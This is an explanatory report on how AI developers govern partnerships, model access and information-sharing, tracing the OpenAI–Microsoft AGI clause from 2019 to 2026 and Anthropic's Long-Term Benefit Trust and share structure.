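# How AI developers govern partnerships and information-sharing with companies and governments

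## What AI developers share with outsiders, and who can set limits

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train advanced AI models. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, and developers get much of both from investors and large cloud companies. They also need customers, outside testers and, increasingly, government consent. In return, they give these outsiders access to models, along with technical knowledge and warnings about danger.

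Governing what AI developers share with outsiders means deciding who may be a partner, what the partner may do with what it receives, and how anyone would find out if it broke those limits. Contracts settle much of this, but companies publish few of them in full.

### From warnings to weights

Sharing is more consequential when the recipient can do more without the developer's further help. Findings and warnings are among the least consequential things to share. For example, a developer that discovers a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, may tell other companies so that they can check their own models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in March 2025 to exchange such information through their industry body, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier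 AI Risks* (2026). The developer doesn't hand over a model, but a description of a working attack can still do damage if it leaks.

Most customers use a model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends a request to the provider's server, which runs the model and returns an answer. DoorDash, the food delivery company, reaches the models behind its voice assistant through an Amazon cloud service, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency. Because the model stays on the provider's machines, the provider can block a request or close an account.

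Testers sometimes need access with the safeguards reduced. Commercial models refuse some requests and separate filters block others, so a tester cannot see what the model could do for someone who got past these defences. A developer can give testers a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse, or switch off the filters. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a malicious tester could use such a version to help with a cyberattack. It also describes deeper levels of access, up to "white-box" access, in which the tester can inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. Even partial access to the internals may let a tester work out how large the model is and how the developer built it.

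Access can extend to intellectual property, such as training methods, source code and model design. FTC staff found that one cloud company, early in its partnership with a developer, listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two might share. Another company described engineers working inside the partner's teams as "the primary vehicle" for passing on such knowledge. Those engineers keep what they learn, even if a contract forbids them to use it at a rival firm. At least one cloud company had its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, a technique called distillation.

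Model weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model without the developer, alter it and strip out its safeguards. Meta put the weights of its Llama 3.1 model online in July 2024 for anyone to download. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. A developer can also give weights to a single holder under contract, but its control then depends on the contract and the holder's security.

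### What each side wants

The largest deals combine investment with cloud computing services. FTC staff studied three of these deals as they stood in September 2024, using the agency's power to demand company documents. The three were Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The developers wanted capital and discounted computing power. The cloud companies received equity, a share of revenue and, in some cases, a right to be consulted on important decisions or told about them in advance.

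Much of the money then came back to the cloud companies, because the developers had to spend it on their investors' cloud services. One cloud company reasoned that its risk was small, since it could resell the hardware or use it internally if the developer ran out of funds. The cloud companies also learned things that other firms could not, such as a developer's customer numbers and the kind of data centre the next generation of models would need.

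A licence lets another company build the developer's model into its own product, such as a search engine or a programming tool. The licensee avoids the cost of training a model, and the developer gains revenue and reaches the licensee's users. Government procurement is a similar commercial arrangement, but the customer is an agency with public powers, and it may want few restrictions on how it uses the model. The broadest term offered is an "all lawful uses" clause, which allows any use the law permits.

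Testing agreements give an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or a private evaluator, access to a model, often before release. The developer hopes to learn of dangers its own staff missed and to gain credibility with regulators and customers. The tester wants deep access, background information and time. Charnock and colleagues report that testers usually get limited access and have days rather than weeks to work. Developers hold back partly because of the risk of leaks and the staff time needed for supervision, but Charnock and colleagues argue that practices from other industries could ease both problems.

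Each company in a threat-sharing agreement wants warnings from the others but worries that sharing its own could harm it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that sharing quickly becomes less valuable once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage.

### Limits from inside the company

A company's legal purpose can restrict its choice of partners. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose founding documents name a benefit to someone other than their stockholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit, but don't specify how much weight each should get.

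Few people can enforce the balance. Directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant to serve, so a member of the public who thinks a partnership conflicts with the mission cannot sue on that ground. Stockholders can sue only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At a private company worth $100 billion, 2% is $2 billion of stock, and holders of that size are likely to include the investors whose partnership is in question. The board must also report to stockholders at least every two years on its pursuit of the benefit, using objectives and standards it sets itself. It need not publish the report or have an outsider certify it unless the company's founding document or bylaws require that.

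No court had ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors until July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* The case concerned a choice of investors, though it did not involve AI. A private public benefit corporation had raised money from two existing backers on terms that could lift their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued the directors who negotiated the deal. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must get the best price when they sell control of it, but Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty.

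He dismissed the suit under a safe harbour in the statute, which protects a decision by informed, disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that boards acting this way should have significant protection and flexibility. An AI developer's board can therefore turn down money for the sake of its mission, and it has almost as much freedom to accept the money.

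OpenAI has an extra layer of oversight because a nonprofit controls its public benefit corporation and appoints the directors. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms she obtained in return for not objecting to the company's restructuring. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a separate agreement with the company.

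These powers are stronger than any the public benefit statute gives. But none of the Delaware commitments mentions the choice of investors or customers. The mission-only rule seems to apply to a partnership only if the partnership raises a safety or security issue, and OpenAI's directors decide first whether it does.

### Limits from contracts and the law

Contracts with existing partners limit a developer's options for new partnerships. FTC staff found exclusivity terms and "parity" terms that stop a developer from favouring its own sales channel. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud. Developers also set limits on customers through usage policies, which list what a customer may not do with a model. To enforce a policy, the developer has to notice a breach, which is difficult if the model runs on a network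 the developer cannot monitor.

Competition law matters most when rivals cooperate. US agencies published guidelines on such collaboration in April 2000 and withdrew them in 2024, which the FTC acknowledges left companies without guidance. On 23 February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked for views on a replacement, including on information and data sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 includes an antitrust exemption, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains, but it is narrower. A warning that a model can help to make biological weapons would probably fall outside it, because the Act is about cybersecurity. A stopgap measure keeps the Act's protections in place only until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber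 threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

An agreement among rivals to slow down goes much further than sharing warnings. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown of development, and that the Trump administration dismissed the idea as an attempt to keep competitors out. People disagree about whether existing law already allows that kind of cooperation, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of contributors in November.

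Procurement law governs how agencies choose suppliers and lets them exclude particular ones. A supply chain risk designation, the measure at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, excludes a company on the grounds that it might sabotage or compromise government systems.

Export controls can cut off whole classes of users at once. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to two of its models. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

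### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing" for three separate activities. The Frontier Model Forum compared them at a workshop in May 2026, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the slides as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
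|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Two-way or many-way | One-way, usually from company to authority | Two-way or many-way |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Main actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

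Suppose an intruder copies part of a model's weights. Response means that the developer's security team cuts off the intruder's access and looks for other damage. Reporting means that the company notifies the authority named by law before the deadline. Sharing means that the company later describes the method of attack to its rivals so that they can fix the same weakness. Unlike the slides, the Forum's written brief lists the direction of incident response as dependent on context. That seems more accurate, since a small incident may never involve anyone outside the company.

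The Forum represents companies that would have to file incident reports. It wants precise, narrow definitions of a reportable incident, and it opposes rules that would require companies to report incidents because they take part in a sharing forum. Companies that expect a penalty will disclose less, but a narrow definition also leaves more near-misses in voluntary channels, where the public cannot see them.

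### Five questions for any arrangement

1. What does the developer share? A press release may speak of "access" and leave open whether the partner gets an ordinary interface, a model without refusals, or the weights.

2. Who chooses the partner? It is not always the developer. In June 2026 OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, as reported by O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

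3. By what criterion? A mission or a safety standard is one possibility. Price, nationality and usefulness to national defence are others, and a contract may state none of them.

4. Who judges whether the partner or the deal meets the criterion? A board that applies its own standard to its own deal has an obvious interest in the answer.

5. Who outside can check? The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the details of how the Forum's members carry out and use their sharing agreement as unclear. Government rules can be just as hard to inspect: the administration had not published its framework for access to frontier models when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, examined it in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

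## OpenAI and Microsoft: a mission test written into a contract, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received a license to its technology, but Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI. The companies later weakened that limit, and they appear to have dropped it in April 2026.

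OpenAI and Microsoft kept most of the contract secret, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for abandoning the nonprofit mission. Microsoft was also a defendant. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and cautions that the latest batch is a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

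### 2019: a licence that stopped at AGI

OpenAI first chose Microsoft for commercial reasons. In 2016 it was running its research on Amazon's cloud when Altman negotiated $50 million of donated computing from Microsoft over three years. He asked Musk by email whether he had any reason not to like Microsoft. Musk replied that he slightly preferred Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to Amazon's Jeff Bezos, and Altman complained about Amazon's contract terms. Neither man raised safety in the messages GeekWire quotes.

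By 2019 OpenAI needed far more computing power, so it set up a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit. The company could raise money from investors but limited what they could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest another billion, and received a capped claim on profits, the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted that the cap was "terribly constraining" because she expected the main financial benefit to come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

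The investment also gave Microsoft a veto over some of OpenAI's decisions. Mergers, changes to the company's structure and similar steps needed approval from a majority of the investing partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total.

The limit on the licence came from the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, uses almost the same words, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The nonprofit's board had the power to decide when OpenAI had met the definition. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Fortune (2024), an AGI system "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".

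If OpenAI had trained a model in 2022 that its board judged to be AGI, Microsoft would have kept its rights to the earlier models and could have continued selling products built on them. But it would have had no claim to the new model, which OpenAI could have licensed to someone else, given away or kept off the market.

The definition was hard to apply. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks how anyone could measure performance at most valuable work before a system is in wide use, especially if legal or ethical concerns slow its adoption. The economic value of many jobs is also hard to measure. A board would therefore have had a lot of discretion, and the two companies had opposite interests in its decision. OpenAI stood to gain full control of its most valuable product, while Microsoft could lose access to the technology it had paid to develop.

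On paper, the board was free to ignore Microsoft's interest. A 2018 investor term sheet, described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), says that the mission "takes precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" and that the board owes duties only to the nonprofit. It also advises investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

### 2023: ten billion dollars and a reported profit test

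Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and a further $10 billion in January 2023. OpenAI spent the money on computing, much of it on Azure. Microsoft's exclusive licence let it do more than send requests to OpenAI's servers. Altman texted Musk in 2020 that OpenAI had given Microsoft "a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products", while OpenAI stayed free to offer the model to others through its own interface. Microsoft also received a share of OpenAI's revenue, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts at 20%.

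The 2023 agreement reportedly redefined AGI in terms of profit. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a summary of a December 2024 report that The Information, a technology news outlet, based on documents OpenAI gave to investors. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which was about $100 billion. OpenAI's revenue in 2023 was $2 billion.

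This test is very different from the Charter's. A system could outperform people at most jobs and still fail it, for example if competition kept prices low or OpenAI chose to give the benefits away. If the report is accurate, OpenAI could not have cut Microsoft off until its technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft and the other early investors everything they were due. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a similar sum, $92 billion, as the target return on its investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

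Accounts of the 2023 terms conflict. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) describes a declaration by the board and a profit threshold as alternative triggers. If the board could act alone, the profit test was much less of an obstacle. In July 2024, OpenAI still stated on its website that the board determined when it had reached AGI, and the explanation Fortune quotes does not mention profits.

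The board's independence also came into question. In November 2023 it fired Altman, and Microsoft's leaders heard only minutes before he did. Within a day Microsoft had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that could hire him and his staff, which it estimated would cost roughly $25 billion. Altman then discussed candidates for a new board with Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Nadella said "No" to one candidate, and Scott said "strong no" to another. Altman returned within days under a new board.

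Microsoft had no seat on that board and no formal vote on its members, but it had helped screen them. The board could declare AGI, and Microsoft had the most to lose if it did.

### October 2025: an expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. A large investment led by the Japanese group SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year. A Microsoft executive testified that the veto his company had obtained in 2019 covered the conversion, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent. OpenAI, for its part, had the AGI clause, under which Microsoft could still lose its access to future models.

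The two companies announced a new agreement on 28 October, and *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the main terms. Microsoft exchanged its capped claim for a stake worth roughly $135 billion, about 27% of the new corporation. OpenAI got Microsoft's support for the restructuring and could now develop some products with other companies. It could also sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud, and release the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, but OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

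An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, but OpenAI still had to make the declaration first. Nothing in the published terms let Microsoft or the panel start the process, so AGI could in principle have arrived without any contractual effect if OpenAI chose not to declare it.

Verification would have ended several of Microsoft's rights:

- its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure's position as the only cloud for OpenAI's API;
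- its share of OpenAI's revenue, although OpenAI would pay what it already owed over a longer period;
- its access to "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, which would otherwise last until 2030.

Microsoft would, however, have kept its most important right, the licence to models and products. The licence now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement does not define. The announcement also excludes model weights and architecture from research IP, so Microsoft's rights to those would have survived a finding of AGI. In 2019 the clause would have denied Microsoft access to an AGI system, but six years later it mainly affected how much Microsoft paid or received and which competitors could sell the same models.

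Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI itself, which The Decoder reports it had not been allowed to do until 2030. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, it had to keep its models below a limit on computing power. OpenAI said the limit was significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

A panel made some sense, because otherwise OpenAI would have been ruling on a question worth billions of dollars to itself. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* raises the question of who would choose the experts. In their announcement, the companies did not name the members or explain how they would be appointed, what evidence they would see, or whether their findings would be public. Each company would have wanted experts who shared its view of the definition. Microsoft's new stake reduced the conflict somewhat, because money that OpenAI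 kept would help raise the value of Microsoft's shares.

### April 2026: AGI drops out of the terms

The panel arrangement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion and would become the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. The same day, OpenAI assured investors in its *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026) that Microsoft's exclusive licence and the definition of AGI had not changed. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft nevertheless "made some noises about disputing" the Amazon deal. It took no legal action.

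On 27 April the companies amended their agreement again. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the changes. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Azure remains the primary cloud and normally gets new products first. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030. These payments are subject to a total cap and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

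Willison reads that last phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and he is probably right, because a declaration of AGI would change little now that the deal has a fixed end date, a cap and a non-exclusive licence. But the announcement does not use the term AGI, and the companies have not published the amended contract, so it is unclear whether the safety guardrails on Microsoft's use of post-AGI models still apply, or whether Microsoft's access to research methods still ends early if someone verifies AGI.

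The end of the revenue share now depends on a date and a sum of money, both of which an accountant can check, so nobody has to judge whether OpenAI has reached AGI.

### What a declaration would have been worth

A simplified calculation shows how much depended on the old clause. It uses the October 2025 terms, because those spell out what AGI would do to the revenue share. The assumptions are:

- OpenAI's revenue is constant from January 2026 to December 2030, at either $50 billion or $100 billion a year.
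- OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of it, the reported rate.
- Under the October 2025 terms, the panel verifies AGI at the end of June 2028, halfway through the period.
- The April 2026 terms apply from January 2026, with a cap of $38 billion that counts payments from that date. The cap comes from PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026); the companies' announcement gives no figure.
- The amounts are what OpenAI owes for the period, even if it pays later.

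| | Revenue of $50 billion a year | Revenue of $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 terms, AGI verified in mid-2028 | $25 billion | $50 billion |
| October 2025 terms, no AGI by the end of 2030 | $50 billion, with payments continuing | $100 billion, with payments continuing |
| April 2026 terms, with or without AGI | $38 billion | $38 billion |

At the lower revenue, OpenAI owes $10 billion a year. Under the old terms, verification in mid-2028 stops the payments after two and a half years and saves OpenAI $25 billion by the end of 2030. Each year of delay would cost OpenAI another $10 billion, so it has a strong reason to declare early and Microsoft has an equally strong reason to object. Under the new terms, a declaration saves OpenAI nothing, and it reaches the cap after 3.8 years, around October 2029.

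If AGI arrives in mid-2028 and OpenAI's revenue stays at $50 billion a year, Microsoft is $13 billion better off under the 2026 terms. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2030, Microsoft is $12 billion worse off. At $100 billion a year, OpenAI would hit the cap in under two years, and Microsoft would be worse off in both cases. So if OpenAI expected fast growth, the cap may have been worth more to it than the AGI clause it gave up. PitchBook expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028 and argues that without it, OpenAI could not break even before its infrastructure bills peak.

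Outsiders have few figures to check such estimates against. Microsoft reported $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior 2026, *Foreign Policy Journal*), but that total combines the revenue share with other commercial income.

### The promise to help a rival

The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The aim is to avoid a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. The details are left to case-by-case agreements, but the Charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

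OpenAI's promise to assist a rival was still in place in April 2026, when Willison found that the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019. The promise gained a little more official backing in the 2025 restructuring, when OpenAI told the Delaware Department of Justice that the new corporation would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, and agreed with the California Attorney General to keep publishing the document. Neither agreement specifically mentions the promise or names anyone to decide when a rival qualifies, so in practice OpenAI would decide for itself.

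OpenAI would find it difficult to keep the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious AGI project and assist it instead. Until April 2026, Microsoft's exclusive licence might have prevented OpenAI from giving its models to another developer without Microsoft's agreement. The non-exclusive licence probably removes that obstacle, but OpenAI still has to repay investors and meet its $250 billion Azure commitment, and it would have trouble doing either if it stopped competing. Since October 2025, Microsoft has also been free to pursue AGI with OpenAI's technology, whether or not OpenAI would consider that effort the kind of safety-conscious project the Charter describes.

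### What the Foundation and the attorneys general can do

After the restructuring, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. It owns a minority of the corporation but keeps control through a special class of stock, Class N, and can appoint and remove directors. The Foundation could replace a board that made a partnership it considered harmful, but it has few ways to stop an individual deal.

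The California agreement lists the decisions that need the Foundation's written approval, including changing the corporation's mission, selling material assets of the business as a whole, and creating new shares that carry a vote on directors. Ordinary licences, cloud contracts and sales to government agencies aren't on the list. A partnership that transferred most of OpenAI's technology might count as a sale of material assets, though the agreement leaves the details to other documents.

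The Foundation's safety and security committee has broader authority because it can act on how OpenAI develops and deploys its models as well as on corporate transactions. The California agreement calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions relating to safety and security. If OpenAI planned to send a partner the weights of a model that could help people make weapons, the committee could probably block the transfer. It would have a much weaker case for blocking an exclusive sales agreement that raised the price of AI but created no new danger.

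California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction in its power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. He can hire experts to examine these transactions at the Foundation's expense. He is also entitled to meet with senior company staff every quarter and with members of a Foundation committee twice a year, and could ask about any partnership at those meetings. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant corporate governance changes. Neither has a general veto over partners, but both reserve the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

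Critics disagree about how much these powers are worth. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, told Obsolete that the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the committee's power to halt a release were "silver linings". Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman in 2023 was at least one attempt to do so, but it was quickly reversed, which on balance supports Weissman's argument.

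The boards of the Foundation and the corporation also overlap. OpenAI promised only that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the Foundation's directors would not sit on the corporation's board. A director who has approved a partnership for the corporation may therefore be asked to judge it again for the Foundation. OpenAI announced the April 2026 amendment without mentioning any decision by the Foundation. Removing an AGI limit from a partner's contract also doesn't clearly fall under any of the approvals on California's list.

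### Safeguard or bargaining chip

The 2019 clause makes most sense as protection for the mission. OpenAI needed a rich partner but did not want that partner to own a technology it thought could change the world. The contract let Microsoft profit from earlier systems while a nonprofit board kept control of the last and most powerful one. In a 2023 text message that became a trial exhibit, Musk worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". The original clause addressed that danger if the board was willing to use it against the company that paid for OpenAI's computers.

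There is early evidence of commercial pressure. In February 2021 Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI's partnerships in 2022, testified that Altman had told her a $100 million revenue target was important for securing Microsoft's next investment. These statements show that OpenAI depended on the goodwill of Microsoft, which would lose out if OpenAI declared AGI. They do not prove that OpenAI would have refused to declare it.

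Microsoft, for its part, worried about depending on OpenAI. In an April 2022 email, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, as GeekWire reported from the trial. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software in its early personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. A clause that could cut off Microsoft's supply of future models made the same outcome more likely, so Microsoft had good reason to make concessions to get the clause removed.

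In their messages, Nadella and his colleagues vetted candidates for the OpenAI nonprofit's board. This is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's conclusion, based on Nadella's testimony, that Microsoft knew everything about OpenAI's commercial operation and nothing about how the nonprofit governed it. Nadella may not have known why the directors fired Altman, but he understood that their replacements mattered.

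In May 2026 the jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the trial did not settle whether the partnership had served the mission. OpenAI's lawyers had argued, among other things, that Musk sued too late. Musk said he would appeal and complained to his followers that the judge had allowed people to loot a charity as long as they kept quiet for a few years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His complaint suggests timing played a large part in the result.

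The companies' changes to the clause are better evidence that it had become more useful to OpenAI in negotiations than as a safeguard, certainly by 2025 and, if the reported definition is right, by 2023. The reported 2023 definition was a profit test that tied AGI to what investors were owed. In October 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, it extended Microsoft's licence to cover AGI. In April 2026 it gave up what remained of the clause in a deal that capped its payments and let it sell through other clouds.

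A defender of OpenAI could argue that the safety committee now provides the safeguard. The committee can halt a dangerous release without anyone agreeing on what AGI means, and long before a system meets the Charter's definition, which is an improvement on waiting for a single declaration. But its powers concern safety and security, while the 2019 clause also dealt with who would own and profit from AGI. Microsoft now has a licence to any models OpenAI builds through 2032, and none of the published terms lets the Foundation revoke it.

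## Anthropic's investors, cloud partners and excluded customers

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and depends on cloud companies for money and computing power. OpenAI tried to limit Microsoft's rights with a clause about AGI. Anthropic instead gives its largest corporate investors shares with almost no votes, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. Anthropic also refuses some customers because of who owns them, although it has taken money from Gulf states that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers authoritarian.

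### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust dates from 2023 and has five seats, for people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It holds Class T stock, which has no financial value but lets the trustees elect and remove directors. They could choose only a few at first, and the number grew in stages, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. Class T directors now hold a majority of the board's seats.

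Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four trustees were in place in October 2026. The fifth seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. According to Anthropic (2026), trustees serve one-year terms, elect their own successors and hold no Anthropic equity.

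In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The biographies of these four trustees support that description, since none of them became known for work on AI safety.

The Trust's right to fill a majority of board seats did not always give its directors a majority of votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, and investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had filled only three of its four seats because it had not replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have outvoted the Trust's three directors with the support of his sister and Razavi, at least until the trustees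 filled the fourth seat.

The trustees' influence over partnerships is mostly indirect. The Trust's Class T stock has no vote on matters put to stockholders as a whole. Anthropic must warn the Trust before taking certain steps, and loops gives as examples transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. If Anthropic planned to give a cloud company the weights of such a model, the trustees could ask their directors to vote against the transfer and replace any who refused. The examples do not include an ordinary cloud contract or a new investor with a small stake.

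Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article from The Wall Street Journal, goes further and reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. The opening summary of Anthropic's share-offering document, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), mentions only the Trust's power to elect and remove directors. The two accounts are compatible if the Trust acts through the board.

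### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and gave stockholders a way to undo it. A large enough supermajority could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rose as the Trust gained seats. For years, outsiders knew little about how this worked. One critic obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published the voting thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, but still thought the Trust might be powerless. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the trust agreement public only in October 2026, as one of 33 exhibits to its share-offering document.

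The offering changed who holds the votes. Anthropic now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose | No |
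| N | Strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The co-founders keep their 50.1% of the vote even if they sell or give away nearly all their other shares. They lose it once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote, their 50.1% is divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes.

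Mowshowitz reads the new rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, outside investors are no longer the main threat to the Trust, because a fund that wanted Anthropic to accept a profitable but dangerous customer could not outvote the founders. But the founders run the company that the Trust is supposed to check, and each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the offering price. They would need the agreement of the employees, who, Rijo reports, lose their voting stock if they join a competitor.

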